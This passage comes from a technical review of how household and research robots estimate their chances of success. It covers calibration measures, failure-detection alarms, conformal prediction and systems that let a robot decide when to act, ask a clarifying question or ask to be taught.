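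Very different risks can produce the same score. If 99 of the 100 runs finished two minutes early and one finished 99 minutes late, the score would again be 0.33. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* acknowledges this problem and suggests giving large losses more weight in the formula, or reporting separate scores for different outcomes. An owner would probably want breakages scored separately from speed.

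A low score can also mean that the task is hard, not that the robot is bad at it. The same paper describes a simulated delivery truck that has to avoid a gang of doughnut thieves. In 10,000 deliveries on one road network, the truck followed the best possible plan, but the thieves caught it slightly more often than it got through, so its score was below zero. The score was much higher on a network with more escape routes.

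All of this depends on how accurate the simulator is. A kitchen is harder to simulate than a road network. To simulate clearing a table, the robot would need to know how heavy the dishes are, how full the glasses are and how easily a plate slides off a stack. If the simulator gets these wrong, all 10,000 runs will repeat the mistake.

### Estimating again after a surprise

An estimate made before the task can quickly go out of date. Conlon and colleagues' solution is to repeat the simulation only when something unexpected happens:

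1. Before the task, the robot simulates it several times, reports an outcome score and stores the positions it expects to be in at each moment.
2. During the task, it compares its real position with the stored predictions once a second.
3. It turns the comparison into a surprise index, which is the total probability of all positions less likely than the real one. An index near 1 means that the position is what the robot expected, and an index near 0 means that it is very surprising.
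4. If the index falls below a threshold chosen by the designer, the robot simulates the rest of the task, including any obstacles it has sensed since the start, and reports a new score. Otherwise it carries on.

Suppose the robot expects to be 3 metres along its path, with a standard deviation of half a metre. If it is at 2.8 metres, the index is about 0.69. If it is at 2 metres, the index is about 0.05, which would trigger a new estimate with most thresholds.

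Conlon and colleagues tested the index on a simulated wheeled robot, with 20 drives in each condition. The index averaged 0.88 when the robot's model of the room was accurate, 0.16 when the robot crossed a rough patch missing from the model, and 0.08 when an unexpected wall blocked its way. The check took about 0.003 seconds, and each new estimate took about 46 seconds. A higher threshold made the robot reassess more often, which made its running estimate more accurate but used more computing time.

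In this experiment, the time spent on new estimates did not count towards the robot's 60-second limit for the drive. A wheeled robot can safely stand still for 46 seconds, but a robot holding a pan of hot oil may not be able to.

Surprise also shows only that the world differs from the model, not how it differs. In the test of different thresholds, the robot could detect the rough patch with a sensor and add it to the model. Without that sensor, it would have simulated the rest of the drive on a smooth floor and reported too much confidence.

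### Reading confidence from the policy

Most work on vision-language-action models needs no simulator because it uses numbers that the policy already computes. The simplest are action probabilities. Some models divide each dimension of movement, such as wrist rotation, into small intervals and assign each interval a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Zollo and Zemel, 2025) averages the probabilities of the chosen intervals and treats the result as the robot's confidence in the whole task. The reasoning is that a model usually gives its chosen movement a high probability in familiar situations, where it is also more likely to succeed.

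However, these probabilities describe the next movement, not the outcome of the task. *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks* (Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an arm moving with an empty gripper, when it makes no difference whether the gripper is open or closed. If the people who gave the demonstrations opened and closed it at random, the model will assign similar probabilities to both and still succeed. Conversely, a model sometimes assigns a high probability to the next arm movement after the robot has already dropped the jar.

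A confidence estimate can also come from the policy's internal features, the numbers its network computes as it turns a picture into a movement. A detector called SAFE feeds these features into a small extra network trained on attempts labelled as successes or failures. Reading the features requires access to the inside of the model, which a company may not allow.

Some policies, including Physical Intelligence's π0, produce movements without giving each one a probability. Software can instead run the policy several times on the same picture and check whether the proposed movements agree. There may be several good ways to do a task, so measuring how far apart the proposals are doesn't work well. If half go left around a box and half go right, they differ a lot even though nothing is wrong. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) therefore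 measures entropy, which is low when the proposals fall into a few clear groups and high when they are scattered.

### How well the estimates match reality

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of whether such numbers are calibrated. Testers group the attempts by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the group's share of the attempts. Suppose a robot states 90% confidence before 60 attempts and succeeds in 48 of them, or 80%. Before another 40 attempts it states 60% confidence and succeeds in 22, or 55%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

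Unlike this measure, the Brier score can detect an estimate that is accurate on average but useless for individual tasks, such as displaying "56%" before every one of Figure's trials. It is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so lower is better. Always stating 56% would score about 0.25, while perfect predictions would score 0.

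Zollo and Zemel measured both for four models in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Each of LIBERO's four task sets has ten tasks with 50 starting positions each, so each combination of model and task set had 500 attempts. The study covered 22 combinations, including some with two compressed versions of one model, OpenVLA. The researchers recorded confidence before the robot's first movement.

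The table shows five of the combinations. Its last column gives the Brier score for always guessing the model's overall success rate on that task set.

| Model and task set | Success rate | Calibration error | Brier score | Brier score of fixed guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MolmoAct, Object | 93.6% | 0.046 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 82.8% | 0.088 | 0.150 | 0.142 |
| UniVLA, Spatial | 97.2% | 0.162 | 0.064 | 0.027 |
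| NORA, long tasks | 67.4% | 0.184 | 0.260 | 0.220 |
| OpenVLA, long tasks | 53.2% | 0.381 | 0.398 | 0.249 |

Calibration error ranged from 0.046 to 0.381, so in the worst case the stated confidence was off by an average of 38 percentage points. UniVLA was badly calibrated even though it succeeded 97% of the time. Because it failed so rarely, nearly all of its calibration error must have come from stated confidence that was too low.

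In all 22 combinations, the fixed guess would have had a better Brier score than the model's own confidence. The comparison slightly favours the fixed guess because it was derived from the same attempts used to score it. Still, for these familiar tasks, an owner would have learned more from the robot's record than from its raw confidence.

Simple corrections can reduce calibration error. Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the robot's confidence over all the versions. This lowered the calibration error from 0.088 to 0.053 for OpenVLA on the Spatial tasks. It made little difference for two of the other three models and very slightly increased the error for MolmoAct. They also found that calibration error could be twice as large for one dimension of movement as for another. In some cases, correcting each dimension separately made the overall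 error almost 20% lower than correcting them all together.

Calibration also depended on the stage of the task, improving sharply until about halfway through and then levelling off or getting worse again. By the middle of the task, the robot had observed more of the situation. Towards the end, a model could have high confidence in its next movement even though the task had already failed.

Francis-Meretzki and colleagues address this by training a small network to predict success throughout the task. The usual approach trains the network to predict the final result from every moment, so if the robot makes a mistake at the end, even a perfect start counts as an example of failure. They instead use a method from reinforcement learning that trains each estimate to match the next one, and only the last to match the actual result. A good start then gets a low estimate only if such starts tend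 to lead to failure.

The results suggest that action probabilities can help detect failures, but only after such training. Without it, simple summaries of the probabilities were close to useless for telling failures from successes. They gave a randomly chosen failed attempt a higher alarm score than a randomly chosen successful one between 40% and 63% of the time, depending on the model and the tasks, where guessing would give 50%. With the new training, a detector that used only action probabilities reached 73% for OpenVLA on simulated tasks that it had not trained on, slightly better than SAFE, which uses internal features.

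### Alarms during a task

A changing percentage is hard to follow while a robot works, so many systems raise an alarm when the estimated risk crosses a threshold. The table compares three of them.

| Detector | Signal | Data needed to train it |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE | the policy's internal features | successful and failed attempts |
| SAFECAST | the same features | the same, plus attempts under deliberately changed conditions |
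| FIPER | unfamiliar camera images together with scattered movements | successful attempts only |

All three set their thresholds by a similar method, called conformal prediction. Researchers run the detector on a set of successful attempts and set the threshold so that most of the attempts score below it. If 90% score below it, about 10% of future successes should set off a false alarm, provided that conditions stay the same. The method does not guarantee how many failures the detector will catch.

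Römer and colleagues designed FIPER for cases where collecting examples of failure would be dangerous. It recognises unfamiliar images by training one network to copy the output of another, whose settings are random and fixed, on images from successful attempts. The copy is poor when an image is unlike those used in training. FIPER raises an alarm only if, over a short period, the images have been unfamiliar and the proposed movements have differed widely from one another.

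The researchers tested it on three simulated tasks and two real ones (folding a rope into a pretzel shape and pushing a chair). The policies were smaller than vision-language-action models, and each could do only one task. The warning time in the table below is the average point at which the alarm went off in failed attempts, as a share of the maximum time allowed.

| Alarm rule | Failures caught | False alarms among successes | Warning time |
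|---|---|---|---|
| Both signals, sensitive threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both signals, cautious threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either signal, sensitive threshold | 100% | 95% | 2% |

Requiring both signals avoids many false alarms, and Römer and colleagues recommend the sensitive threshold as the best compromise. But it still raises a false alarm in 35% of successful attempts, which would be a nuisance at home. Suppose a robot succeeds at a chore 90 times in 100. With the sensitive threshold, the detector would catch about nine of the ten failures and raise about 32 false alarms, so more than three quarters of its alarms would be false. With the cautious threshold, it would catch about seven failures and raise about 14 false alarms. As the robot improves, a larger share of the alarms would be false, because there would be fewer failures to catch.

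Results also varied by task. FIPER's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures it caught and the share of successes it did not flag, was 96% for pushing the chair but 66% for sorting blocks. An owner would need to know both the robot's and the detector's record on each chore.

### Whether estimates hold up on unfamiliar tasks

The argument for self-assessment is strongest where the robot has no track record, so its confidence estimates need to work on unfamiliar tasks. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues tested failure detectors on tasks used in training and on tasks held out of it. The table gives the chance that a detector scores a random failed attempt as riskier than a random successful one. "Improved" means SAFE's network trained with the new method.

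| Policy and robot | Detector | Tasks in training | Held-out tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | SAFE | 71% | 57% |
| π0-FAST, real Franka arm | improved | 80% | 68% |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | SAFE | 76% | 70% |
| OpenVLA, real WidowX arm | improved | 84% | 71% |
| π0, simulation | SAFE | 80% | 65% |
| π0, simulation | improved | 89% | 83% |

Both detectors did worse on held-out tasks in all six combinations of policy and robot that the researchers tested, including three that the table leaves out. On the real Franka arm, SAFE did only a little better than guessing. The new training helped there, but with OpenVLA in simulation it lowered the result on held-out tasks from 69% to 65%.

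The stated probabilities also got worse. On the Franka arm, SAFE's Brier score rose from 0.220 on tasks it was trained on to 0.288 on held-out tasks. Half of the attempts in this data set failed, and always stating 50% would have scored 0.25, better than SAFE did on the held-out tasks. The improved version's score rose from 0.150 to 0.215, so on held-out tasks it was only slightly better than always stating 50%.

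Even this test was fairly easy. The held-out tasks were new to the detector but not necessarily to the policy, and on the real arms they all involved picking things up and putting them down, like the training tasks. The detector would have to generalize further if an owner asked the robot to wring out a cloth.

Thresholds can also perform worse than intended. FIPER's cautious threshold should have kept false alarms between 1% and 10%, depending on the setting. In tests that included altered objects and starting positions, it set off false alarms in 16% of successful attempts. The researchers calibrated it on only 10 to 50 successes per task, which may explain part of the difference.

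One response is to train and calibrate the detector on changed conditions from the start. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding distracting objects, changing the background and rewording the instructions. For "pick up the cube and place it in the bowl," the researchers might put a plush toy nearby or ask the robot to "grab the cube and drop it inside the bowl." They then test the detector on larger changes, including new objects, new tasks and different lighting.

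On a real arm, SAFECAST separated failures from successes better than SAFE with both of the policies tested. On a scale where an alarm that always rings scores 0, SAFECAST scored 0.38 to SAFE's 0.26 with π0, and 0.67 to 0.55 with π0-FAST. With π0, it also had a higher F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of failures caught, at 0.54 to SAFE's 0.41. An alarm that always rings would have had an F1 score of 0.73, because more than half of the attempts failed and F1 gives no credit for staying silent during a success. Even allowing for this, 0.54 is low for a detector that an owner would rely on to know when to step in.

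Rajaprakash and colleagues point out that performance may still drop when a change is unlike any in the training data. A maker can anticipate clutter and different lighting, but not everything in a stranger's kitchen. Detectors depend on past attempts, as records do, so they still have some of the problem that self-assessment was meant to solve.

A robot could report only that a situation is unfamiliar, without estimating its chance of success. This would be more honest than giving a precise but unreliable percentage, but robots often succeed in unfamiliar situations. In Römer and colleagues' comparison, one detector that looked only for unfamiliar images raised an alarm in 76% of successful attempts, so an owner would soon learn to ignore it.

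### Warnings that come early enough

A correct warning can prevent harm only if it comes early enough for someone to act on it. If a robot is about to knock over a glass, the alarm has to come early enough for the arm to stop before it touches the glass. In the earlier cost comparison, only warnings this early can raise c, the share of failures in which a watcher prevents the harm. An alarm that goes off after the glass has fallen can still be correct, and it may alert the owner to the mess sooner.

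Most published figures don't separate the two. FIPER's average warning time of 30% is measured from the start of the attempt, not from when something went wrong. In a chore with a three-minute limit, that puts the average alarm at 54 seconds, which is early if the robot drops a plate after two minutes but too late if it drops the plate after 40 seconds. The results for the Franka arm in the table above are even less informative about timing, because they count an alarm as correct at any point up to the end of the attempt.

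Some detectors look accurate mainly because they raise alarms late. Römer and colleagues found that adding up uncertainty over the whole attempt can improve accuracy but makes alarms much later. Failed attempts usually last longer than successful ones, so their totals grow larger, and the detector is in effect responding to the robot taking too long. Using only the uncertainty from the most recent moments gave earlier warnings. They also propose a score that rates correct alarms higher the earlier they come. This is an improvement, but it still doesn't show whether the alarm came before the damage.

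An estimate made before the robot moves always leaves time to intervene, but it is based on the least information about how the task will go. Zollo and Zemel suggest a compromise, in which the robot starts the task but checks its confidence again when it gets close to an object. They illustrate it with a simulated robot putting a wine bottle on a rack. In one attempt, confidence fell sharply between 20% and 40% of the way through. The robot had not yet touched the bottle, which it later knocked over, so stopping at the 40% mark would have prevented the accident. In another attempt, confidence was low at the start but recovered, and the robot succeeded, so stopping it at the start would have been a mistake.

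These are hand-picked examples, and the researchers also show an attempt in which confidence dipped during the grasp but the robot still succeeded. The proposal also assumes that the robot can tell when it is about to touch something, and the researchers did not build a way to detect this. But the check comes at a sensible point, when the robot has seen the bottle clearly and can still back away.

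## The view that the robot should decide when to act, ask or be taught

An owner who gets a percentage or an alarm still has to decide what to do next. Some researchers want the robot to make that decision. It would work alone when it predicts that it will succeed, ask a question when the request is unclear, and ask for a demonstration when it can't do the job.

If a robot reliably stops and asks at the right moments, its owner has much less to learn. The owner doesn't need to study its record, interpret "70%" or know that screwing in a bulb is harder for it than unscrewing one. The owner can also do something else while the robot works, whereas under ordinary supervision a person has to watch the whole job to catch the few moments that matter.

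How much this saves depends on how often the robot fails without asking. Let r be the share of jobs in which the robot asks, a the cost of answering, and m the share of jobs that fail without a request. If an answer always prevents the failure, the expected cost of one use is ra + mF. With the earlier invented success rate of 80% and failure cost of 50, leaving the robot alone costs 10 and watching it costs 8. Suppose the robot asks in a quarter of its jobs and each answer costs 5. If 4% of jobs still fail without a request, the cost is 1.25 + 2 = 3.25, far less than watching. If 15% do, the cost is 1.25 + 7.5 = 8.75, so watching is better.

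### Choosing among the robot's own proposals

The most complete version of the idea comes from Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*. They call it uncertainty-aware policy steering. "Steering" means leaving the policy as it is and choosing among the movements it proposes. This works with any policy that proposes different movements each time it runs. The system works in five steps:

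1. The policy proposes ten sequences of movements.
2. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras will see after a given movement, works out where each proposal leads. The policy plans only a short stretch at a time, so the two networks take turns. The world model predicts a picture, and the policy continues from it.
3. A vision-language model describes each predicted result in a sentence, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." The software merges descriptions that mean the same thing.
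4. A vision-language model reads the user's instruction and the descriptions as a multiple-choice question, with "none of the above" as an extra option. It gives each option a probability.
5. The software discards every option whose probability is below a cut-off.

If one movement remains, the robot carries it out. If several options remain, it asks the user which one they meant, adds the answer to the instruction and chooses again. If only "none of the above" remains, it asks a person to take the controls and show it what to do.

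The table shows an example from the paper, in which a robot must put a block into a hole. The 35% cut-off is an illustration.

| Request | Fails to insert | Back left | Back right | None | Robot's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the hole in the back left corner | 5% | 83% | 7% | 5% | acts |
| the hole on my dominant-hand side | 4% | 42% | 39% | 15% | asks "left or right?" |
| the front left hole | 1% | 5% | 7% | 87% | asks for teaching |

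Vision-language models tend to be overconfident in this role. Suppose all ten proposals put the block in the right-hand hole and the user has asked for the dominant-hand side. A model that only compares the options will choose the right-hand hole because no other hole was proposed. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model list what the user might mean, estimate how likely each meaning is, and judge the options under each meaning. An option's final probability is the average of its probabilities under the different meanings, weighted by how likely each meaning is.

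For example, suppose the model assigns equal probability to left and right. If the user means right, the model gives the right-hand hole 90% and "none" 10%. If the user means left, it gives the right-hand hole 10% and "none" 90%. Both options average 50%, so both pass the cut-off and the robot asks instead of assuming its user is right-handed.

### Setting the cut-off with conformal prediction

The robot asks about everything if the cut-off is too low, and discards correct options and acts wrongly if it is too high. Conformal prediction, which also sets the alarm thresholds of several failure detectors, finds the cut-off from examples with known answers. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) explains that the method works with any model, even one whose probabilities are badly wrong.

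The designer first collects calibration cases, each consisting of a scene, an instruction and the options that a person has marked as correct. Each case's score is 1 minus the probability that the model gave the correct option. A score near 0 means that the model was confident in the correct option, and a score near 1 means that it gave that option almost no probability. If several options are correct, Yuan and colleagues use the one with the lowest probability, and if the job has several stages, they use the stage with the highest score.

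The designer then chooses an error budget ε, the share of cases in which the robot may leave out a correct option, and sorts the scores from smallest to largest. With N calibration cases, the threshold is the score in position (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Yuan and colleagues used 80 cases and a budget of 15%. That gives 81 × 0.85 = 68.85, so the threshold is the 69th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, the robot keeps every option whose probability is at least 0.35.

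This works because a new request's score, though still unknown, is equally likely to take any of the 81 places when ranked with the other 80 scores, provided the request comes from the same source as those cases. The chance that it falls in the first 69 is 69/81, or 85.2%, and whenever it does, the correct option passes the cut-off.

This argument holds even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate. But poor probabilities make the robot less useful, because the cut-off has to be so low that many wrong options pass it too. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores are random noise, the guarantee still holds but the sets of options are useless. A robot with such a model would ask about nearly everything.

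The 85% is also an average over all the calibration sets that the designer might have collected. For any one set of 80 cases, the true figure can be anywhere from about 77% to 92% by chance.

### KnowNo and the robot that can do anything it plans

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use conformal prediction for robots that plan in language. In its system, KnowNo, a language model writes four possible next steps, and the software adds "an option not listed here." The robot asks for help if more than one option passes the cut-off. For instance, if someone tells it to put "the bowl" in the microwave and a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter, it should ask which one.

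KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out any step it chooses, that the text given to the language model correctly describes the objects in the scene, and that the person answers faithfully. In a test in an office kitchen, a mobile robot chose a correct plan in 87% of trials, above its target of 85%, but completed the task in only 76%. It asked for help in 67%.

Owners of a general-purpose robot most need to know about the 11-point gap between planning and doing. Policy steering takes the robot's skill into account when choosing among options, because each option describes the predicted result of a movement the policy has proposed. If none of the proposed movements would work, "none of the above" should be the only option left.

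### Who decides when a person steps in

Yuan and colleagues compared their system with two methods from interactive imitation learning. Ordinary imitation learning trains a robot to copy demonstrations, which rarely show how to recover from a mistake, so a small error can put the robot in a situation its training data didn't cover. Interactive imitation learning adds the missing data by having a person correct the robot in the situations it gets into. The methods differ in who decides when the person steps in.

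In HG-DAgger, a person watches every attempt and takes over whenever they see fit, which roboticists call human-gated learning. EnsembleDAgger is robot-gated, meaning that the robot decides when to ask for help. The designers train several versions of the policy, and the robot asks when the versions' outputs for the next movement differ by more than a set amount. *Physical AI* describes another robot-gated method, ThriftyDAgger, in which the robot asks for help in unfamiliar situations and also when the estimated chance of completing the task is low.

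Disagreement between versions of a policy can be harmless, as can scattered proposals from a single policy. It can also fail to match a person's judgment. *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism* (2025) shows this in a driving simulator, where uncertainty estimates did not match the moments when a person would step in, such as when the car in front suddenly turned right. The paper adds that a fixed threshold cannot adapt as the policy improves.

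Yuan and colleagues tested the three methods on two tasks with a real Franka arm. In the cup task, the robot put a cup into one of two bins, labelled "clean" and "dirty." In the block task, which takes more precision, it inserted a table leg into one of two holes. Each task had 40 test cases. Half of the instructions were clear ("the cup should end up in the left bin"), and half were ambiguous ("just put the cup away").

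The researchers measured human effort by the intervention rate, the share of time steps in which a person controlled the robot, counting each clarifying question as one step. On the cup task, the rate was 0.06 for policy steering, 0.10 for HG-DAgger and 0.16 for EnsembleDAgger. On the block task, the rates were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26, in the same order. In a simulated task of placing a nut on a peg, they were 0.058, 0.20 and 0.27.

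This measure doesn't count the time someone must spend watching every HG-DAgger attempt from start to finish, so the small difference on the block task understates how much attention policy steering saves. But it also undercounts the effort of answering a question, which takes a person far longer than one time step, especially if they have to come in from another room. A fair comparison for an owner would count minutes of attention.

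### Performance after retraining

The researchers used the corrections to improve each policy, with the same number of corrected attempts for every method. They left the original policy unchanged and trained a small network to predict the difference between the policy's movement and the person's. A second network determines when to apply the correction. Policy steering applies it to only five of the ten proposals, so the robot can still use its old ways of doing the job.

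The table shows success rates on the real arm, each measured over 20 trials. "Uncalibrated steering" is an earlier system, Forewarn, which also chooses among proposals but never asks the user what they meant.

| Method | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| EnsembleDAgger, retrained | 40% | 50% | 30% | 35% |
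| HG-DAgger, retrained | 50% | 55% | 30% | 40% |
| Uncalibrated steering | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% |
| Policy steering | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% |
| Policy steering, retrained | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% |

The retrained system succeeded in 85% of the cup trials and 72.5% of the block trials, counting both clear and ambiguous instructions. Most of the improvement came before retraining. The original policy took in pictures but no instructions, so it chose a bin without regard to what the user had said. Selecting the proposal that fitted a clear instruction raised the success rate on the cup task from 35% to at least 80%. Retraining then added one success in 20 trials for clear instructions and three in 20 for ambiguous ones.

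The table's comparison with the DAgger methods can't show whether corrections the robot requests teach it better than corrections a person chooses, because neither method had a model choosing among proposals or asking which bin the person meant.

Asking for clarification helped with ambiguous requests. On the cup task, uncalibrated steering carried out a wrong action in eight of the 20 ambiguous trials, and policy steering before retraining did so in two. The questions were also reasonably well chosen. By contrast, some versions asked for clarification almost every time when the vision-language model reasoned step by step about the instruction before giving its probabilities.

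The evidence that the robot can recognise its own lack of skill is much weaker. The tests on the real arm included 20 cases with clear instructions. The policy's proposals all failed at the grasping stage in one of these cases and at the placing stage in five. Even in those cases, the policy had been trained to put a cup in either bin and happened not to propose the right one. No test involved a task the robot had never practised, such as rinsing the cup.

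### What the guarantee does not cover

The guarantee is that the correct options stay in the set, not that the job gets done. If the robot can't do a job and asks to be taught, that counts as a correct choice even though the job isn't done. A robot with no useful skills could meet an 85% target by always asking to be taught.

The guarantee also depends on new cases coming from the same source as the calibration cases. Otherwise, the new score is no longer equally likely to take any rank among the calibration scores. Yuan and colleagues used new instructions in the simulated task, but on the real arm they drew the test instructions from the same list they had used for calibration, with the same cup and bins. An owner will use other words, cups and rooms, so an 85% target from the laboratory may mean little there.

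Calibrating in each home would address this, but someone has to label the cases. Ren and colleagues suggest that a robot could collect cases while working with its user, who would say what they wanted each time. In their experiments, labelling 400 cases took between 1.5 and 4 hours. The calibration also stops being valid when the robot learns something, because its proposals change, so Yuan and colleagues calibrated again after retraining.

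Even under familiar conditions, the 85% is an average across all cases. According to Angelopoulos and Bates, the simple form of the method tends to fall short of the target on hard cases and exceed it on easy ones. A robot that keeps the correct option in 95% of easy requests and 75% of hard ones would meet an 85% target if the two were equally common.

The guarantee does not cover errors by the world model. Yuan and colleagues assume that the model's predictions match what really happens and that the descriptions are correct and complete. If the world model predicts that a cup will land upright and the cup tips over, the system will have chosen the wrong movement with high confidence, without asking. The researchers attribute the weaker results on the block and nut tasks to the difficulty of predicting precise contact between objects. Many household jobs, including plugging in a lamp or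 closing a full drawer, involve this kind of contact.

An error budget of 15% treats all errors alike, whether the robot puts a clean cup in the dirty bin or drops it on a tiled floor, so the errors it allows can still be harmful. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend a broader set of methods called risk control when some mistakes are worse than others. An owner could also ask for a smaller budget, but the number of calibration cases needed grows quickly as the budget shrinks. A budget of one error in 1,000 requires at least 999 cases. With fewer cases, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the robot has to keep every option and ask every time.

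### Tests on vision-language-action models

The policy in these experiments was a diffusion policy, a network that gradually turns random noise into a movement. It learned one job from about 100 demonstrations. Yuan and colleagues write that their method would work with any policy that produces varied proposals, including a vision-language-action model, but they did not test it with one. For a household robot, the method would also need a world model that covers everything the robot might do, and theirs learned from 350 recordings of a single job.

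Vision-language-action models have made a simpler choice, between acting and asking, but only in simulation. In *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues (2026) gave each model a library of demonstrations to consult during a task. A small added network predicts how far the model's next movement will be from an expert's. If the predicted distance is above a threshold, the robot asks, and the expert provides the movement.

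Their calibration uses whole tasks, which is closer to what an owner cares about. The researchers run the calibration tasks with each possible threshold and count the failures. They keep only the thresholds with so few failures that the result would be unlikely if the true failure rate were above the user's limit. Then they choose the one that makes the robot ask least often. This is practical in a simulator, which can reset the scene each time, but in a kitchen somebody would have to put everything back after each attempt.

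The system reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations of model and task set. With the π0-FAST model, average success rose from 62.8% to 72.0%. Asking equally often but at random moments raised it only to 65.5%, so most of the gain came from the timing of the requests.

But the robot often asked for help. With π0-FAST, it did so at 42% to 45% of its decision points on three of the task sets and at 66% on the longest tasks, where it reached 42.7% success against a target of only 40%. An owner who has to provide about every second movement is close to operating the robot by hand, and would still see it fail more than half of the longer jobs. The expert in the experiment was another trained policy, which doesn't tire as a person would.

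Liu and colleagues also added the expert's movements to the library. Over several rounds the robot succeeded more often and asked for help less often, although each round needed a new calibration. This supports the idea that a robot that asks for help can come to need less of it, if its owner tolerates more failures and requests in the early rounds.

### Asking only when help is likely to be useful

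All of these systems treat the person as a source of correct answers, but people can misread the situation, answer late or make things worse, and the quality of their corrections varies with experience. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, therefore had a robot estimate both whether it would make progress alone and whether help would improve matters.

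The request system learned from 134 recorded missions in a simulator, in which a robot explored tunnels and a person could set a point for it to drive to. The system earns a reward when a request leads to help that increases the explored area. It loses points if the help achieves nothing, or if nobody responds and the robot does well without help. One part of the network predicts the robot's progress without help, and another predicts how useful help would be.

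The researchers then tested it with 20 people, most of them novices, who supervised a four-legged Spot robot exploring outdoors. Each person did three ten-minute sessions, one without alerts, one with alerts from a fixed rule and one with the learned alerts. The fixed rule raised an alert when the robot had barely moved for 12 seconds or had explored nothing new for ten seconds. The participants also had to check whether the robot had identified objects correctly, so they could not watch it all the time.

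| Measure | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by help and progress | none | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With the learned alerts, the robot explored about 14% more than with the fixed rule and interrupted people less. Participants also reported the lowest workload. The robot recovered slightly faster after an alert, but that difference could be due to chance.

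The real participants were mostly novices, so the comparison with experts comes from simulated helpers. Jiang and colleagues modelled these helpers on the behaviour of 27 people in an earlier study and ran 50 simulated missions with novice helpers and 50 with experts.

| Simulated helper | Alerts | Area explored | Time to recover | Area per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | fixed rule | 190 m² | 101 s | 4.7 m² |
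| Novice | learned | 217 m² | 41 s | 16.7 m² |
| Expert | fixed rule | 199 m² | 71 s | 8.3 m² |
| Expert | learned | 232 m² | 29 s | 21.1 m² |

The learned alerts helped both novices and experts, and novices with these alerts explored more than experts with the fixed rule. In this simulation, the timing of the robot's requests mattered more than the helper's expertise. That is encouraging for home robots, whose owners will mostly be novices. However, the simulated helpers responded immediately to every alert, which real owners won't do.

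Exploring also carries little risk, because a robot stuck in a tunnel loses time but nothing breaks while it waits. The learned system was less likely to ask for help when it expected little benefit, even if it was making no progress. A robot that can't manage a pan of hot oil should stop whether or not its owner is likely to be able to help, so a home version would need to decide whether to stop separately from whether to ask.

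### When the robot fails to ask

Critics of this approach can point out that it leaves the owner unprepared for the failures that matter most. An owner who has never learned the robot's limits will assume all is well when the robot doesn't ask a question. If the robot is wrong about its own ability, neither of them will notice in time.

The cup experiment gives this objection some support. Before retraining, policy steering took a wrong action in three of the 40 trials and asked for teaching in seven, once unnecessarily. After retraining, it never asked for teaching, and all six remaining failures were wrong actions it took without recognising the problem. The rise from three wrong actions to six is small enough to be chance. But a robot that learns from its requests will tend to fix the weaknesses it can detect, so a growing share of its failures will come without warning.

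Defenders can reply that users also learn a robot's limits from its requests. An owner whose robot keeps asking for help with glass jars learns that it has trouble with glass, without reading a record. Alerts also don't stop people from noticing things themselves. Jiang and colleagues' participants said they decided when to step in mainly from what they could see, such as the robot slowing down, standing still or going back over ground it had already covered. They valued the alerts most when they were busy with the other task. Their trust in the robot did not differ significantly between the three conditions, so there was no sign that alerts made them overconfident. However, half an hour with a robot is too short for habits to form.

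This reply is convincing for failures that are easy to notice, such as a robot that has stopped moving. But a robot that puts the cup in the wrong bin moves just as smoothly as one that puts it in the right bin. Policy steering already produces a sentence describing what each movement should achieve, and the robot could say it aloud. If it announced that it was about to put the cup in the left bin, an owner within earshot could object. The announcement would reveal that the robot had misunderstood which bin to use, but not that it had wrongly predicted the cup would land upright.

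## The view that people learn a robot's limits by seeing and teaching it

Supporters of this view hold that owners learn a robot's limits best from specific cases, by watching it work, previewing what it is about to do and teaching it themselves. An owner can learn how often to expect trouble from a 70% success rate with glasses, but seeing the gripper slide down a wet glass also lets them guess what will happen with a wet bottle.

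Few people will study a table of results before asking a robot for a cup. Owners would therefore have to learn mostly through the robot's ordinary interface, including what it says when it starts, how it responds to a request it can't carry out, and what it shows before it moves.

### Explaining limits before or after a misunderstanding

A robot can describe its limits at the start or wait until something goes wrong. Reimann, Hindriks and colleagues (2025), in *What Can You Say to a Robot?*, compared the two in a mock restaurant. They recruited 120 people and analysed the results of 113. Each person ordered food three times from ARI, a humanoid robot waiter that worked without an operator, and met one of three versions:

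- The baseline robot apologised when it detected a problem and carried on.
- The reactive robot, on detecting a problem, said what it had understood and what it had expected to hear.
- The proactive robot began by saying that it would seat the guest and take the order, that it might mishear, and that the guest should then repeat the information.

| Average after the first order | Baseline | Reactive | Proactive |
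|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment (out of 5) | 3.34 | 3.49 | 3.93 |
| Willingness to use the robot again (out of 5) | 3.48 | 3.69 | 4.00 |
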